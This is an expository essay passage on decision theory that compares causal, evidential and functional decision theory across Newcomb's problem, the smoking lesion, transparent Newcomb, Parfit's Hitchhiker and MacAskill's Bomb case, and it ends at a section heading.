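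We could keep expanding what counts as the choice until every reward that depends only on the mind passed the test. In the notation of the previous section, *c*(*m*) is the choice that mind *m* makes. If we let *c*(*m*) be *m* itself, an agent's "choice" includes everything about its mind. No two different minds then make the same choice, so all these rewards are choice-determined, including a reward for choosing alphabetically.

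That would also undermine the claim by Yudkowsky and Soares that FDT appears to do best on fair problems. MacAskill mentions a world in which people burn followers of FDT at the stake. If an agent's whole decision theory counted as part of its choice, this world would count as a fair problem, and FDT would be the worst theory to follow in it. He considers the claim weak anyway, because they can't define the class of fair problems or explain why it is interesting.

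A natural restriction is that an agent must be able to select an option by comparing the options' results. Leong's program does this when it calculates that choosing B slowly brings the largest reward and then idles. Yudkowsky's program apparently does it too when it rewrites itself to choose alphabetically for an hour. Leong counts a reward for alphabetical choosers as unfair, so he needs some reason to treat rewriting differently from idling. He could say that idling leaves the program's method of choosing intact, while rewriting replaces it. He would then have to say which parts of a program belong to its method, which is hard to decide for a program that stops checking its calculations to save time.

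## The smoking lesion and Newcomb's problem compared

A hidden trait can determine what happens to an agent even when no predictor reads it. In the smoking lesion, which Yudkowsky and Soares credit to the philosopher Brian Skyrms, smoking is harmless. Smokers often die of lung cancer because a lesion causes both the cancer and a love of smoking. People can't detect the lesion or do anything about it. The question is whether someone who would enjoy smoking should smoke.

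In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, 99% of people with the lesion get the cancer, and 1% of people without it do. Smoking is worth $1,000 and not dying of cancer is worth $1,000,000. If everyone with the lesion smokes and nobody else does, a smoker can expect $11,000 and an abstainer $990,000. Two-boxing and one-boxing have the same expected payoffs when the predictor is right 99% of the time. Gibbard and Harper saw that the two problems differ only in their labels under CDT and EDT. EDT recommends not smoking for the same reason that it recommends taking one box. CDT recommends smoking because smoking adds $1,000 whether or not the lesion is there.

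Neal knows of nobody who thinks the agent in the smoking lesion problem should abstain from smoking. Schwarz, in *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, says almost everyone thinks abstaining is the wrong advice. Yet many people would smoke in this problem and take only one box from Omega.

### The same gains and losses

Leong's *Counterfactuals* (2019) removes the element of chance. Everyone with the lesion smokes and gets cancer, nobody else does either, and Omega never errs. The lesion lies outside the core of the brain and influences it by sending hormones. The two problems then match line by line:

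| | Smoking lesion | Newcomb's problem |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier state | The lesion | The agent's brain |
| What it causes | Smoking and cancer | The choice and the prediction |
| Small gain | A cigarette | $1,000 |
| Big loss | Cancer | Missing the $1,000,000 |
| Who gets both | Everyone who smokes | Everyone who takes both boxes |
| Who gets neither | Everyone who abstains | Everyone who takes one box |

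Now imagine a one-boxer taking both boxes. On the usual one-boxing view, the imagined agent has a two-boxer's brain, so Omega leaves the second box empty. But when we imagine a non-smoker lighting a cigarette, we don't give him the lesion, and he stays healthy. Leong asks why we let the earlier state change in one case and not in the other. (Two-boxers who follow CDT have no such puzzle, because they hold it fixed in both.)

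The grouping argument doesn't separate the smoking lesion from Newcomb's problem. In Leong's version, all smokers get one outcome and all abstainers get another, so the reward is choice-determined and abstainers do better. Yudkowsky's stricter requirement does exclude the lesion, because the rule that produces cancer refers to something other than how the agent chooses. Omega also examines the brain rather than the choice itself, but only to predict the choice.

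### Which links can we cut?

One explanation is that the lesion is further from the decision, because it has to act through the brain. Leong thinks the kind of link matters more than the distance. The link between brain and decision is so tight that we can hardly imagine a mismatch without a contradiction. We could imagine a chip that takes the brain's output and makes the final decision, but that would add an entirely new element, and we would hardly be discussing the same problem. The link between the lesion and the brain is looser, because we can imagine that the hormones never reach the brain. That contradicts the statement of the problem, but it is physically possible.

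We still need a reason to count a lesion whose hormones don't reach their target as part of the same problem. Leong's second criterion concerns what each part of the story is for. The brain is there to make decisions and Omega is there to predict them, so the problem seems ruined if either fails in its role. The lesion is there both to influence behaviour and to cause cancer, so the problem still seems intact if the lesion only causes cancer. On his account, then, convention as well as physics determines which counterfactuals we accept.

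However, the hormone story works only for a smoker who wonders about abstaining. He has the lesion, so we can imagine that its hormones never reach his brain, and that he abstains but still gets cancer. Leong's own example is a non-smoker who wonders about smoking, and he has no lesion and no hormones to block. To make him smoke, we would have to supply the hormones some other way, perhaps by injection. This is also physically possible, but the injection is as much a new element as the chip that Leong rejected.

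Tightness also doesn't explain why the prediction changes. Even if the imagined agent has a two-boxer's brain, a cable in Omega's scanner could come loose, and Omega might then fill the box by mistake, leaving the two-boxer with $1,001,000. This is no more of a contradiction than a stray hormone, and only the second criterion excludes the loose cable.

That criterion is doubtful. If the lesion had no influence on smoking, smoking would not be correlated with cancer, and the problem would not be interesting. Leong could reply that the influence fails only in the imagined case, but a two-boxer can equally say that Omega errs only in the imagined case. The brain also has two roles in Newcomb's problem, producing the choice and giving Omega something to read. If we may imagine the lesion without one of its roles, it isn't clear why we may not do the same with the brain. Leong can answer that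 Omega would then have nothing left to do, but this makes the verdict depend on whether the story includes a separate character whose only job is to predict.

A variant in the comments on *Smoking lesion as a counterexample to CDT* somewhat supports Leong's criteria. Omega examines Susan before she is born. If it foresees that she will smoke, it gives her a lesion that will probably cause cancer and has no other detectable effect. Only Omega's prediction connects this lesion to her smoking, so cutting that connection would leave Omega without a purpose. By Leong's criteria, the lesion should now change with the imagined choice, and a one-boxer has the same reason to abstain from smoking as to leave the $1,000. This differs from the original problem, where the lesion causes the smoking, though the commenter regards the variant as just a more exact specification of it.

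### A lesion doesn't model the agent

Yudkowsky and Soares explain the difference by how each correlation arises. Omega models the agent's decision procedure, but a lesion doesn't. So when a follower of FDT imagines her decision procedure giving a different output, the prediction also changes in the imagined case, while the lesion stays the same. She therefore takes one box and smokes, although Gibbard and Harper had argued that a rational agent can't consistently do both.

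They support this with a test from Yudkowsky's earlier manuscript. Suppose we offer a follower of CDT two binding contracts. One commits her to taking one box and takes effect before Omega makes its prediction. The other commits her to refusing cigarettes and takes effect before the cancer spreads. She will sign the first, because it makes a full box much more likely, and reject the second, because it does nothing for her health. So the two problems differ even by the standards of CDT. A two-boxer can accept this and reply that signing a contract before the prediction is a different act from choosing after it. Also, in Leong's version, nobody with the lesion could keep the second contract.

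To apply FDT in detail, Yudkowsky and Soares use a somewhat contrived setup in which Fiona has one of two sets of preferences. With the lesion, a cigarette is worth $1,000 to her, and without it she would pay $1 to avoid one. Each set of preferences goes with a different decision procedure, and she can't tell which she is running. Let *p* be her probability that she has the lesion. If she does have it, she calculates that smoking is better by *p* × $1,000, because the output of the procedure that goes with the lesion controls her act only if she has the lesion. So she smokes, even though she doesn't know whether she likes smoking.

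### The tickle defence

Most people do know whether they want a cigarette. In 1982, the philosopher Ellery Eells used this fact to argue that EDT recommends smoking after all. His argument is called the tickle defense, after a thought experiment that Khan (2023) describes in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*. An agent feels a tickle in his left little finger exactly when the million is in the box. Once he has noticed whether the tickle is there, he can't learn anything more about the money from his choice.

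Eells thought that an agent's own beliefs and desires can do the work of the tickle, because a hidden cause can influence a choice only by influencing what the agent believes or wants. Let *C* be the hidden cause, *A* the act, and *T* a full description of the agent's beliefs and desires. In Khan's notation, the claim is:

- P(*A* | *T* and *C*) = P(*A* | *T* and not *C*).

For an agent who knows *T*, the act is therefore no evidence about *C*, and so no evidence about cancer.

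Suppose 1,000 people have the lesion and 1,000 don't. Of those with the lesion, 900 feel an urge to smoke, compared with 100 of those without it. Whether or not they have the lesion, 80% of the people who feel the urge smoke, and 10% of the people who don't feel it smoke.

| | Smokers who have the lesion | Abstainers who have the lesion |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 730 of 900 (81%) | 270 of 1,100 (25%) |
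| People with the urge | 720 of 800 (90%) | 180 of 200 (90%) |
| People without the urge | 10 of 100 (10%) | 90 of 900 (10%) |

In the population as a whole, smoking is strong evidence of the lesion. But someone who has noticed the urge already has a 90% chance of having the lesion, and abstaining doesn't lower that chance. The defence also implies that we should compare the smoker with an abstainer who feels the same urge, and the remaining difference between their minds has nothing to do with cancer.

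In Leong's version, no such abstainer exists. Everyone with the lesion smokes, so if the urge reveals the lesion, an agent who notices the urge knows he will smoke. Abstaining then has a probability of zero, so EDT can't assign it a value.

The urge can also be useful evidence for a follower of CDT. *Smoking lesion as a counterexample to CDT* describes a case devised by the philosopher Andy Egan, in which a rare gene causes people to smoke and also makes smoking dangerous for them. If Susan judges the danger by how rare the gene is, it seems tiny, and she should smoke according to CDT. But anyone who smokes very probably has the gene. A commenter replies that a follower of CDT can treat the urge as ordinary evidence about her genes. If the danger then outweighs the pleasure, Susan should abstain according to CDT.

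### When there is no tickle

Eells's reasoning leads to taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. The forum post *The smoking lesion doesn't really distinguish EDT from CDT* accepts this reasoning for smoking but not for Newcomb's problem, because Omega predicts the act and not the inclination. Neal shows that the reasoning can also fail for smoking. In his story, everybody wants to smoke and knows all the facts, and interviews find no difference in beliefs or desires between smokers and abstainers. The lesion makes people more likely to decide by a rule, such as CDT, that recommends smoking. Since smokers and abstainers feel the same urge, only the choice is evidence of the lesion, so EDT recommends abstaining.

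Ahmed had dismissed this kind of lesion as absurd because a realistic lesion would also cause smoking among people who had never heard of the correlation, and CDT and EDT give those people the same advice. Neal answers that in his story everyone has heard of it. Eells objected that a hidden cause can't affect which rule a rational agent uses. Neal replies that this assumes nobody has made a mistake about decision theory, and the long dispute over Newcomb's problem shows that careful people make such mistakes for decades.

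Neal would smoke anyway, and he thinks the same reasoning supports two-boxing with a predictor that relies on ordinary statistics. He asks whether you should pay a small sum to find out if you have the lesion. EDT seems to recommend paying and then smoking whatever the result, which he considers clearly irrational. Ahmed says of a similar test in Newcomb's problem that the agent faces a different problem once it has the result, because its act is no longer a sign of anything. That makes EDT's advice consistent, but it is still odd to pay for information that leads to the same act either way.

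The tickle defence also needs an account of how agents come to know their own beliefs and desires. Khan describes Huttegger's attempt to provide one, which builds on Skyrms. As the agent deliberates, it becomes more inclined towards whichever act currently looks better, and it uses this growing inclination as evidence. In Newcomb's problem, this process leads a follower of EDT to take both boxes. Khan shows that the process doesn't reliably make EDT and CDT agree in Death in Damascus.

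### Refusing the cigarette

Some people accept the parallel and would abstain from smoking. *Chocolate Ice Cream After All?* defends evidential reasoning in a medical problem of this kind and denies that the tickle defence applies to the standard version. A commenter on *Smoking lesion as a counterexample to CDT* imagines a lesion that also weakens people's resistance and makes them more prone to rationalise smoking. Choosing to smoke is then further evidence of the lesion, even for someone who already knows they want to smoke, so the commenter would abstain.

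Another reader objected that smoking doesn't cause cancer in the smoking lesion problem. The commenter answered that taking two boxes doesn't cause the second box to be empty, either. Omega responds to some property of the brain that causes both the prediction and the choice, just as the lesion causes both the cancer and the smoking. This is a good reply to anyone who one-boxes only because one-boxers tend to be rich. It is less effective against a follower of FDT, who doesn't treat all common causes alike.

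### Is the problem well defined?

Other people reject the question. A commenter on *The smoking lesion doesn't really distinguish EDT from CDT* says that you should smoke if the lesion doesn't affect reasoning, because a decision reached by reasoning then isn't correlated with cancer. If the lesion does affect reasoning, the commenter says, the question is ill defined because you may be unable to carry out some strategies. Similarly, a reply to Leong's post says that a procedure with a built-in disposition to smoke is no longer FDT, so it makes no sense to ask what FDT would do if it had the lesion. The informal problem is still worth studying, since people often have to decide without fully knowing their own minds.

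Yudkowsky and Soares find the same fault when they consider an agent who follows EDT. If she lives among others like her, none of them smoke, so smoking can't be correlated with the lesion and her belief that it is correlated is false. Her belief could be true only if she lived among people who decide differently from her and she didn't know this. They call the smoking lesion problem "badly confused" and recommend that philosophers abandon it.

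They would rather test EDT with a case called XOR Blackmail. An honest predictor learns whether a house has termites, which would do $1,000,000 worth of damage. It sends the owner a letter only if exactly one of these is true:

- The house has no termites, and the owner will pay the predictor $1,000 on receiving the letter.
- The house has termites, and the owner will not pay.

Once the letter has arrived, paying shows that there are no termites, so a follower of EDT pays. Knowing her own desires perfectly doesn't help her, because the letter links paying to the absence of termites whatever she wants. Followers of CDT and FDT refuse, since paying doesn't get rid of termites.

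The charge that the lesion problem is ill defined also suggests a better reason than Leong's for treating it differently from Newcomb's problem. If everyone enjoyed smoking and adopted FDT, everyone would smoke, with or without the lesion, and the perfect correlation would disappear. If everyone adopted FDT in Newcomb's problem, everyone would take one box and Omega would predict it. Omega stays accurate however people decide, because it examines whatever procedure they use. The lesion's correlation with smoking lasts only while people decide the way those in the original data did. A two-boxer will still deny that a correlation, however durable, is a reason to give up $1,000. But for anyone who lets the prediction change with the imagined choice, this difference is a reason to keep the lesion fixed, and it doesn't depend on what each part of the story is for.

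## When the agent can see the prediction

In the smoking lesion problem, people can't detect the lesion, and in Newcomb's problem the agent can't see into the second box until it has chosen. Now suppose both boxes are transparent. The agent sees $1,000 in one box and $1,000,000 in the other, and must decide whether to leave the $1,000 behind. Yudkowsky and Soares credit this version to Gary Drescher.

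In Arbital's *Transparent Newcomb's Problem*, Omega fills the second box if and only if it predicts that the agent will take only that box on seeing it full. Omega can't simply fill the box for everyone who will end up taking only one, because some people might take both boxes if the second is full and only the second if it is empty. Such a person would take both if Omega filled the box and one if it didn't, so Omega would break the simpler rule either way. For someone with the opposite habits, Omega would follow that rule whatever it did, so the rule wouldn't determine what to put in the box. Arbital's rule avoids both problems because it depends only on how the agent would respond to a full box.

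Since the choice can now depend on what the agent sees, we need to know its policy, meaning what it would do in front of a full box and what it would do in front of an empty one. There are four policies. If Omega never errs, they lead to these results:

| If the second box is full | If the second box is empty | What the agent sees | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes one box | Takes one box | A full box | $1,000,000 |
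| Takes one box | Takes both | A full box | $1,000,000 |
| Takes both | Takes one box | An empty box | $0 |
| Takes both | Takes both | An empty box | $1,000 |

An agent never sees the million if it would respond by taking both boxes. So when an agent that took one box asks what it would have got by taking both, the two-boxer it imagines differs from it in what it has seen as well as in how it decides. In the ordinary problem, the box is closed, so both would have seen the same thing.

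The agent in the third row ends up taking only the second box, like the agents in the first two rows, but gets nothing, so the number of boxes taken no longer determines the reward. The reward is choice-determined only if we count the whole policy as the choice. But to rank the agents, we only need to know how they would respond to a full box. Those who would take only that box get $1,000,000, and the others get at most $1,000.

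### What the million does to CDT and EDT

A follower of CDT takes both boxes for the usual reason, and a follower of EDT now does the same. In the ordinary problem, taking one box was evidence that it held the million, but an agent who can already see the million gets no further evidence from her choice. According to Arbital, when she imagines taking both boxes, she concludes that Omega has made its first mistake, not that her eyes are deceiving her.

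Omega can foresee this too. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) works out the cost when Omega is right 99% of the time. A follower of either theory takes both boxes whatever she sees, so she can expect:

- 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000, which is $11,000.

If she could bind herself beforehand to take only the second box whenever it was full, she could expect:

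- 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000, which is $990,010.

She would accept that offer under either theory. The paper then imagines an agent who never made the commitment, wishes it had, and decides to act as if it had. The paper calls this *updatelessness* rather than "policy selection", because choosing a policy isn't enough. An agent who compares the four policies after updating on the fact that the box is full will still find that taking both boxes brings $1,001,000 and taking one brings $1,000,000. The agent has to compare them using the probabilities it had before it looked.

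FDT reaches the same choice by changing the output of the agent's procedure, as it does in the ordinary problem. On seeing the million, a follower of FDT asks what would happen if her procedure responded to a full box by taking both boxes. Omega's prediction depends on the same procedure, so she imagines that in 99 cases out of 100 the box would be empty. Yudkowsky and Soares find it remarkable that she imagines this while looking at a full box.

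They also argue that a follower of EDT would pay to wear a blindfold, since she expects seeing the boxes to cost her a fortune. This is awkward for anyone who thinks that free information should never hurt a rational agent. Followers of CDT avoid the difficulty in this problem, because they take both boxes with or without the blindfold.

What the agent sees in the second box is also evidence about its later choice, and about everything that choice depends on. If Omega never errs, the evidence is conclusive. Arbital describes a trick that uses this, which it credits to Yudkowsky and Jack LaSota. The agent has until evening to choose, and resolves to take one box if and only if the S&P 500, an index of American share prices, rises that day. If the second box is full, Omega has foreseen a rise, and the agent can borrow money to bet on it. The profit could easily exceed $1,000,000.

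### Erasing what the agent saw

Leong points out in *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* that an agent who faces a perfect predictor and sees the million is certain to take one box, so it doesn't strictly make sense to ask what the agent should do. He suggests *erasure*, which means dropping known facts until more than one choice is consistent with the rest.

We first drop the information about which choice the agent will make. The full box reveals that choice, so we also have to drop the fact that the agent sees it. We then consider all the agents that might have been in the room. Some see a million and take one box, while others see an empty box and take both. We also have to care about whoever is there at the end, whatever they have seen, and not only about the agent who sees a million. One-boxing then brings $1,000,000 and two-boxing $1,000.

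Leong's claim that the reward now depends only on whether the agent ultimately takes one box or two overlooks an agent that would take both boxes if it saw they were full, but ends up taking a single empty box. His conclusion still holds because this agent does even worse than the ordinary two-boxer.

A more serious difficulty is that erasure doesn't tell us which fact to drop. Leong returned to the problem in November 2019, in *Transparent Newcomb’s Problem and the limitations of the Erasure framing*. He lists three assumptions that can't all hold for a two-boxer:

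- The agent sees $1,000,000 in the box.
- Omega puts the money there only if it predicts that the agent will take one box on seeing it.
- Omega never errs.

If we drop the first assumption, two-boxing brings $1,000, as before. If we instead keep the first and drop the third, the two-boxer sees a million dollars that Omega left by mistake and gets $1,001,000. Both alternatives are consistent, but they give opposite advice. Leong prefers to change the first assumption, though he thinks the choice is a matter of social convention, not mathematics.

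### Inputs that describe an impossible situation

The rule also has a gap. Omega has to predict what each agent would do on seeing a full box, but if Omega never errs, a two-boxer can never see one. Supposing that he does leads to a contradiction, from which any conclusion follows.

Leong had worked on this problem in *Counterfactuals for Perfect Predictors*, using Parfit's Hitchhiker, a case in which a driver rescues a stranded traveller only if he expects the traveller to pay him afterwards. In Leong's version, the traveller loses 50 units of utility by paying and 1,000,000 by dying in the desert, and the driver is a perfect predictor. A traveller who never pays will never reach the town, so it is unclear what the driver predicts about such a traveller's behaviour there. Leong considers letting the traveller say "I commit to not paying" in that situation, but he can't see how anyone could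 meaningfully commit to an action in a situation that can't arise.

His solution is to separate a situation from the input that represents it. A traveller who pays does reach the town, and along the way he observes that he was in the desert, that time passed, and that he is now in town. We can feed the same series of observations to the decision procedure of the traveller who never pays. The procedure must respond somehow, and we define its response as what that traveller would have done in town. Let *o* be the observations, *f* the function that turns observations into a label for the world they describe, and *d* the procedure of the traveller who never pays. The driver predicts *d*(*f*(*o*)), which is "don't pay", and drives on.

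The same method works for the boxes. Omega gives the two-boxer's procedure the input "the second box is full", gets the answer "take both", and leaves the box empty. The two-boxer never has to actually see a full box. Leong later added that updateless decision theory already relied on something very similar, because its policies specify an output for every possible input, including inputs that a given agent could never truthfully receive.

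We can work out Omega's prediction this way, but the prediction then depends on how the procedure handles an input it may recognise as false. Suppose an agent knows that it is a two-boxer and that Omega never errs. If it sees a full box, it might conclude that somebody is tricking it and refuse to touch anything. Leong notes that the agent could still think its own model of the world is wrong. That seems reasonable, but then its response to the input shows what it would do if it doubted the rules of the problem.

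### "You or a simulation of you"

In the November post, Leong weakens the observation "you see a full box" to "you see a full box, or Omega simulates you seeing one", instead of erasing it as he had before. A two-boxer satisfies the weaker statement because Omega simulates him seeing a full box. His simulated counterpart takes both boxes, so the real two-boxer finds his box empty.

Leong admits that this is nearly the same as erasing the observation, since we already knew that Omega was simulating the agent. But he finds it easier to argue that we are still discussing the same problem when we weaken an assumption than when we delete it. He also asks whether the agent made the best choice, instead of what the agent should choose, which has only one possible answer.

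The weaker statement assumes that Omega works by simulation. In his January post, Leong had said that Omega might instead predict the choice by high-level reasoning, without running a complete copy of the agent. If so, nobody, not even a simulated person, sees a full box in the two-boxer's case. The method of impossible inputs is more general, because Omega could work out by reasoning alone how a procedure responds to an input.

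Leong also denies that the agent might be the simulation. He thinks Omega needs to copy only the parts of the mind that make decisions, so the copy needn't be the same person or even have the same goals. Several readers disagreed. One thought that a perfect simulation is pretty much you, since it makes every relevant decision identically. Another argued that there is no sharp line between a person and a simulation, because we could replace someone's neurons with tiny machines one at a time and then move the process into software, so decision theory couldn't have different rules for the two. Leong replied that if he sold you a Michael Jackson CD with a forged signature, he would have lied even if the forgery matched the original atom for atom. The example shows that two identical things can have different histories, but not that the difference should matter to an agent choosing between boxes.

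### An argument over a short program

One reader didn't see why the two-boxer's case needed any of this. He argued that Omega could simulate the two-boxer, show the simulation a simulated full box and see what happened. To support this, he wrote a short Haskell program in which two-boxing was a consistent outcome, and asked Leong which part he disagreed with.

Leong answered that a valid proof can still have a false premise, and that anyone who formalises an informally stated problem also has to justify the formalisation. The reader replied that the program *was* his formalisation and that all its premises were open to inspection. Leong explained that people usually state the problem as "you see a full box", while a program like this one models "you or a simulation of you sees a full box". He agreed with the change but thought it needed a defence. The reader accepted this and concluded that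 they had no real disagreement, because Leong was only trying to justify what people were already doing.

Both of them could be right. In a program of this kind, Omega is a function that calls the agent's function with the input "full". If the agent's function returns "both", Omega leaves the box empty and calls it again with the input "empty". The program runs without a contradiction, and the two-boxer gets $1,000. But it never pays out on a two-boxer's response to a full box, so it can't show what an agent who sees a real million would get by taking both boxes. We can use the program to answer a question about functions, but someone has to argue separately that this was the question the agent was asking.

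### Letting Omega make mistakes

We can avoid the impossible situation by letting the predictor err occasionally. In *Counterfactuals for Perfect Predictors*, Leong supposes that the driver draws a number from 1 to 10,000. If he draws 1, he picks up the traveller regardless of his prediction, and otherwise he predicts perfectly. Even if the driver draws 120, we can easily imagine that he drew 1 instead. A traveller who never pays could then have been in town, and we can say what he would have done there.

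Arbital makes Omega fallible for a similar reason. If Omega were infallible, an agent in front of a full box would have to consider something visibly impossible. Arbital's Omega has instead been right in a couple of dozen games, or is right 99% of the time but not 99.9%. The record covers only the people who saw a full box, all of whom took only that box. Some people who saw an empty box were indignant, and presumably insisted that they would have left the $1,000 behind if the box had been full. According to Arbital, they were probably wrong about themselves, given Omega's record, but nobody can check because they never faced a full box.

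A small chance of error gives EDT an answer, since the agent can now condition on seeing a full box and taking both. It isn't the answer that one-boxers want. Let *e* be the chance that Omega errs. However small *e* is, as long as it isn't zero, an agent who conditions on what it has seen expects $1,001,000 from both boxes and $1,000,000 from one. Before it looks, the policy of taking one box when the second is full, and both when it is empty, is better than always taking both by:

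- (1 − 2*e*) × $1,000,000 − (1 − *e*) × $1,000.

With *e* at 1%, that is $979,010. The two comparisons disagree by almost a million dollars, and making *e* smaller only widens the gap.

Another reason for caution, from Leong, is that an agent may reasonably want to act differently in front of a perfect predictor than in front of one that almost never errs. If so, we can't use a result about the nearly perfect predictor to decide how to act in front of the perfect one.

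### The visible million

All but the last of these methods set aside what the agent can see. Schwarz objects to this in *On Functional Decision Theory*. If there is a million dollars in the box, taking both boxes would get you a million and a thousand. The follower of FDT considers what would be in the box if her theory recommended something else, but Schwarz finds this beside the point because "you can see" what is in the box.

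He makes the same objection about an empty box. It is an ordinary box, and nothing you do can affect its contents, so if you took it, you would get an empty box. He grants that if the predictor is very reliable, the English sentence may have a reading on which you would have got a million, but he thinks the other reading is the natural one.

Part of his objection concerns what a follower of FDT evaluates. When she considers taking both boxes from a full display, she mostly imagines an empty display, where she can't perform that act. Schwarz notices the same thing in a case where you can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1. Under FDT you should refuse, because people who refuse are less likely to be blackmailed. The advantage of refusing comes entirely from cases in which you aren't blackmailed. "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table", he writes. He therefore suggests that defenders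 of FDT stop describing their theory as a claim about what would happen if the agent *performed* the act.

He also asks whether FDT would still give the same answers to other problems if it gave a different answer to one. In the transparent case, we would need to know whether the imagined two-boxer still takes both boxes when he sees that the large one is empty, or takes only one. The two-boxer would get either $1,000 or nothing, and the advice is the same either way, but it might change in a problem with different payoffs.

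Schwarz admits that none of this proves FDT wrong. He thinks it would be insane not to pay the $1, while Yudkowsky and Soares think paying is irrational. Neither side can prove its view from neutral premises.

### Bomb

MacAskill describes a case with higher stakes in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. You must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb, and if you take Left, you will burn slowly to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated you and put the bomb in Left if and only if she predicted that you would take Right. Her failure rate is one in a trillion trillion. She left a note explaining that she predicted Right, so the bomb is in Left. You are the last person in the universe, you have a happy life, and no predictor will ever affect you again.

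Under CDT and EDT, you should pay the $100. Under FDT, according to MacAskill, you should take Left, because if your procedure had chosen Left, the simulation would have chosen it too, there would almost certainly be no bomb, and you would save $100. MacAskill thinks taking Left breaks a rule that any decision theory should respect. The rule, which he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, is that when you are certain what each act will bring, you should choose the one that brings the most. He expects the objection that nobody should be completely certain of anything, and replies that a similar rule for near certainty would work just as well.

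FDT's advice to take Left assumes a limit on how much the agent values avoiding this death. Suppose that value is *L* dollars. An agent whose policy is to take Left even on seeing a bomb burns only when the predictor errs, so the policy costs *L* divided by a trillion trillion on average. An agent whose policy is to take Right on seeing a bomb almost always pays $100. Taking Left is the cheaper policy as long as *L* is less than about a hundred trillion trillion dollars.

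Leong erases the observation of the million because only one choice is consistent with it, which leaves no decision to discuss. That reason doesn't apply in Bomb, where the predictor can err, so you could see the bomb and take either box. The advice to take Left therefore needs some other support.

### Replies to Bomb

The bomb is in front of you, so if you take Left, you burn, and the predictor has made her one mistake in a trillion trillion. You therefore can't reply that if you took Left, there would never have been a bomb.

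Demski gives a better reply in a comment on the critique. He thinks a decision problem should come with a well-specified way of getting agents into it, which he calls its "construction". He would judge agents by how well they deal with that construction. MacAskill starts the story when the bomb is already visible, but the failure rate he gives the predictor implies that other outcomes were possible. Under those probabilities, the policy of taking Left does best.

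MacAskill had already answered a version of this with an example. Suppose you thought you preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus, but then you tasted both and found you prefer hummus. By your earlier probabilities you should still choose avocado, which is absurd. Demski replies that the best policy under those earlier probabilities is to eat whichever you turn out to prefer, so an updateless agent uses what it has learned and orders the hummus. Choosing the best policy in advance and choosing the best act afterwards lead to the same behaviour in most situations, but not in Bomb or the transparent problem.

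Another commenter asks what the predictor's simulation saw. If it saw no bomb in Left, it would have taken Left, and the predictor would have left that box empty. A real agent who sees a bomb then knows that the predictor made a mistake. The agent's response to a bomb did not affect the prediction, so even an updateless agent pays the $100. The advice to take Left applies only if the simulation saw a bomb. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as “commitment theory”* (2026) therefore restates the case so that Omega predicts how you will respond to seeing the bomb, and recasts FDT as a theory of commitment. The commenter thinks the objection does succeed in this version against applying updateless decision theory to humans, because they may care about themselves without caring about their copies.

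Other defenders rely on the link between the agent and the predictor. *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* (2021) responds to MacAskill's charge, and *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) argues that the agent and the predictor depend on the same decision procedure, so we shouldn't imagine one changing without the other. This explains why followers of FDT rarely see a bomb, but it doesn't help an agent who does see one, since the link has already failed in her case.

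MacAskill can accept that it is good to be the kind of person who takes Left. He proposes using CDT to evaluate dispositions and acts separately, so the best disposition may sometimes produce a bad act. He also argues that the best theory for someone to follow depends on what the world is like. Suppose his daughter has to choose between boxes that a long-dead predictor filled. He would hope that she followed EDT or FDT if he didn't know what was inside, but CDT if he knew and she didn't.

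### Can a seen fact be an irrelevant difference?

The grouping argument let us ignore whether a two-boxer thinks quickly or slowly, because Omega pays both the same. It doesn't let us ignore what an agent sees in a transparent box, because the contents of the box are most of the reward. But if Omega never errs, the policy determines what the agent sees, as the four rows of the table show, so we can still rank the policies without describing what each agent has seen separately.

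If Omega can err, two agents with the same policy may see different things and receive different amounts. We can ignore what they see only by averaging over the possibilities, which is reasonable when choosing a policy in advance. But suppose an agent sees that both boxes are full and asks what she would get by taking both. She would get $1,001,000, and what a two-boxer would get in front of an empty box doesn't answer her question. Followers of FDT can still argue that she should act on the policy she would have chosen beforehand, but in Bomb they have to defend that advice to someone who knows that following it will kill her.

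## Whether agents with different minds can be compared fairly

A decision theory constructs a counterfactual for each act, works out the payoffs and recommends the act with the best one. In *What makes counterfactuals comparable?* (2020), Leong asks when it is fair to compare two counterfactuals, using a drug trial as an example. Suppose one group takes aspirin and reports less pain than a group that doesn't. This is evidence that aspirin relieves pain, unless the first group was healthy and most of the second had cancer. If a theory's counterfactuals differ in some way besides the act that affects the payoffs, comparing them seems to be the same mistake as comparing those two groups.

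A follower of causal decision theory (CDT) will say that one-boxers compare agents unfairly when they set winnings from full boxes against winnings from empty ones. Leong was surprised by how little the forum where he posted had discussed comparability. Philosophers had been arguing about it since the 1970s, but mostly in terms of money.

### "Why ain'cha rich?"

One-boxers often ask two-boxers, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" Two-boxers usually reply, as Gibbard and Harper (1978) did in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, that a good predictor can make irrational people rich. Lewis agrees in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), but he calls these people "pre-rewarded" because "rewarded" suggests that their choice causes the payment. In his view, two-boxers never had a choice about whether to have a million.

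Lewis then asks whether one-boxers must accept this answer. If a predictor could also make people rich for being irrational by the standards of EDT, both sides would have to agree that riches prove nothing. So he imagines a predictor who fills the box only for people he expects to make whichever choice is irrational under EDT. Let *m*₁ be the agent's probability that the million is there if she takes one box, and *m*₂ her probability that it is there if she takes both. EDT favours one box if *m*₁ − *m*₂ is more than 0.001. There are three cases:

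- If *m*₁ − *m*₂ is more than 0.001, taking both boxes is irrational, so the predictor fills the box for two-boxers. But then *m*₁ is close to 0 and *m*₂ is close to 1.
- If *m*₁ − *m*₂ is less than 0.001, taking one box is irrational, so he fills it for one-boxers. But then *m*₁ is close to 1 and *m*₂ is close to 0.
- If *m*₁ − *m*₂ is exactly 0.001, neither choice is irrational, so he never fills the box. But then *m*₁ and *m*₂ are both 0.

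All three cases are contradictory, so no such predictor is possible. Once the predictor convinces people that an act will bring a million, evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends that act. A follower of EDT could miss a million by being rational only if the loss came as a surprise, whereas two-boxers expect to miss it. Lewis concludes, with regret, that the argument is a standoff.

Some people suggested to Lewis that a follower of EDT might be sure of acting rationally, infer that there was no million for her, and take both boxes. He replied that someone who is already sure what she will do is no longer deliberating. *Richness and rationality* (2018) also holds that the argument from riches doesn't settle the dispute over CDT.

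### Blue eyes and a fair coin

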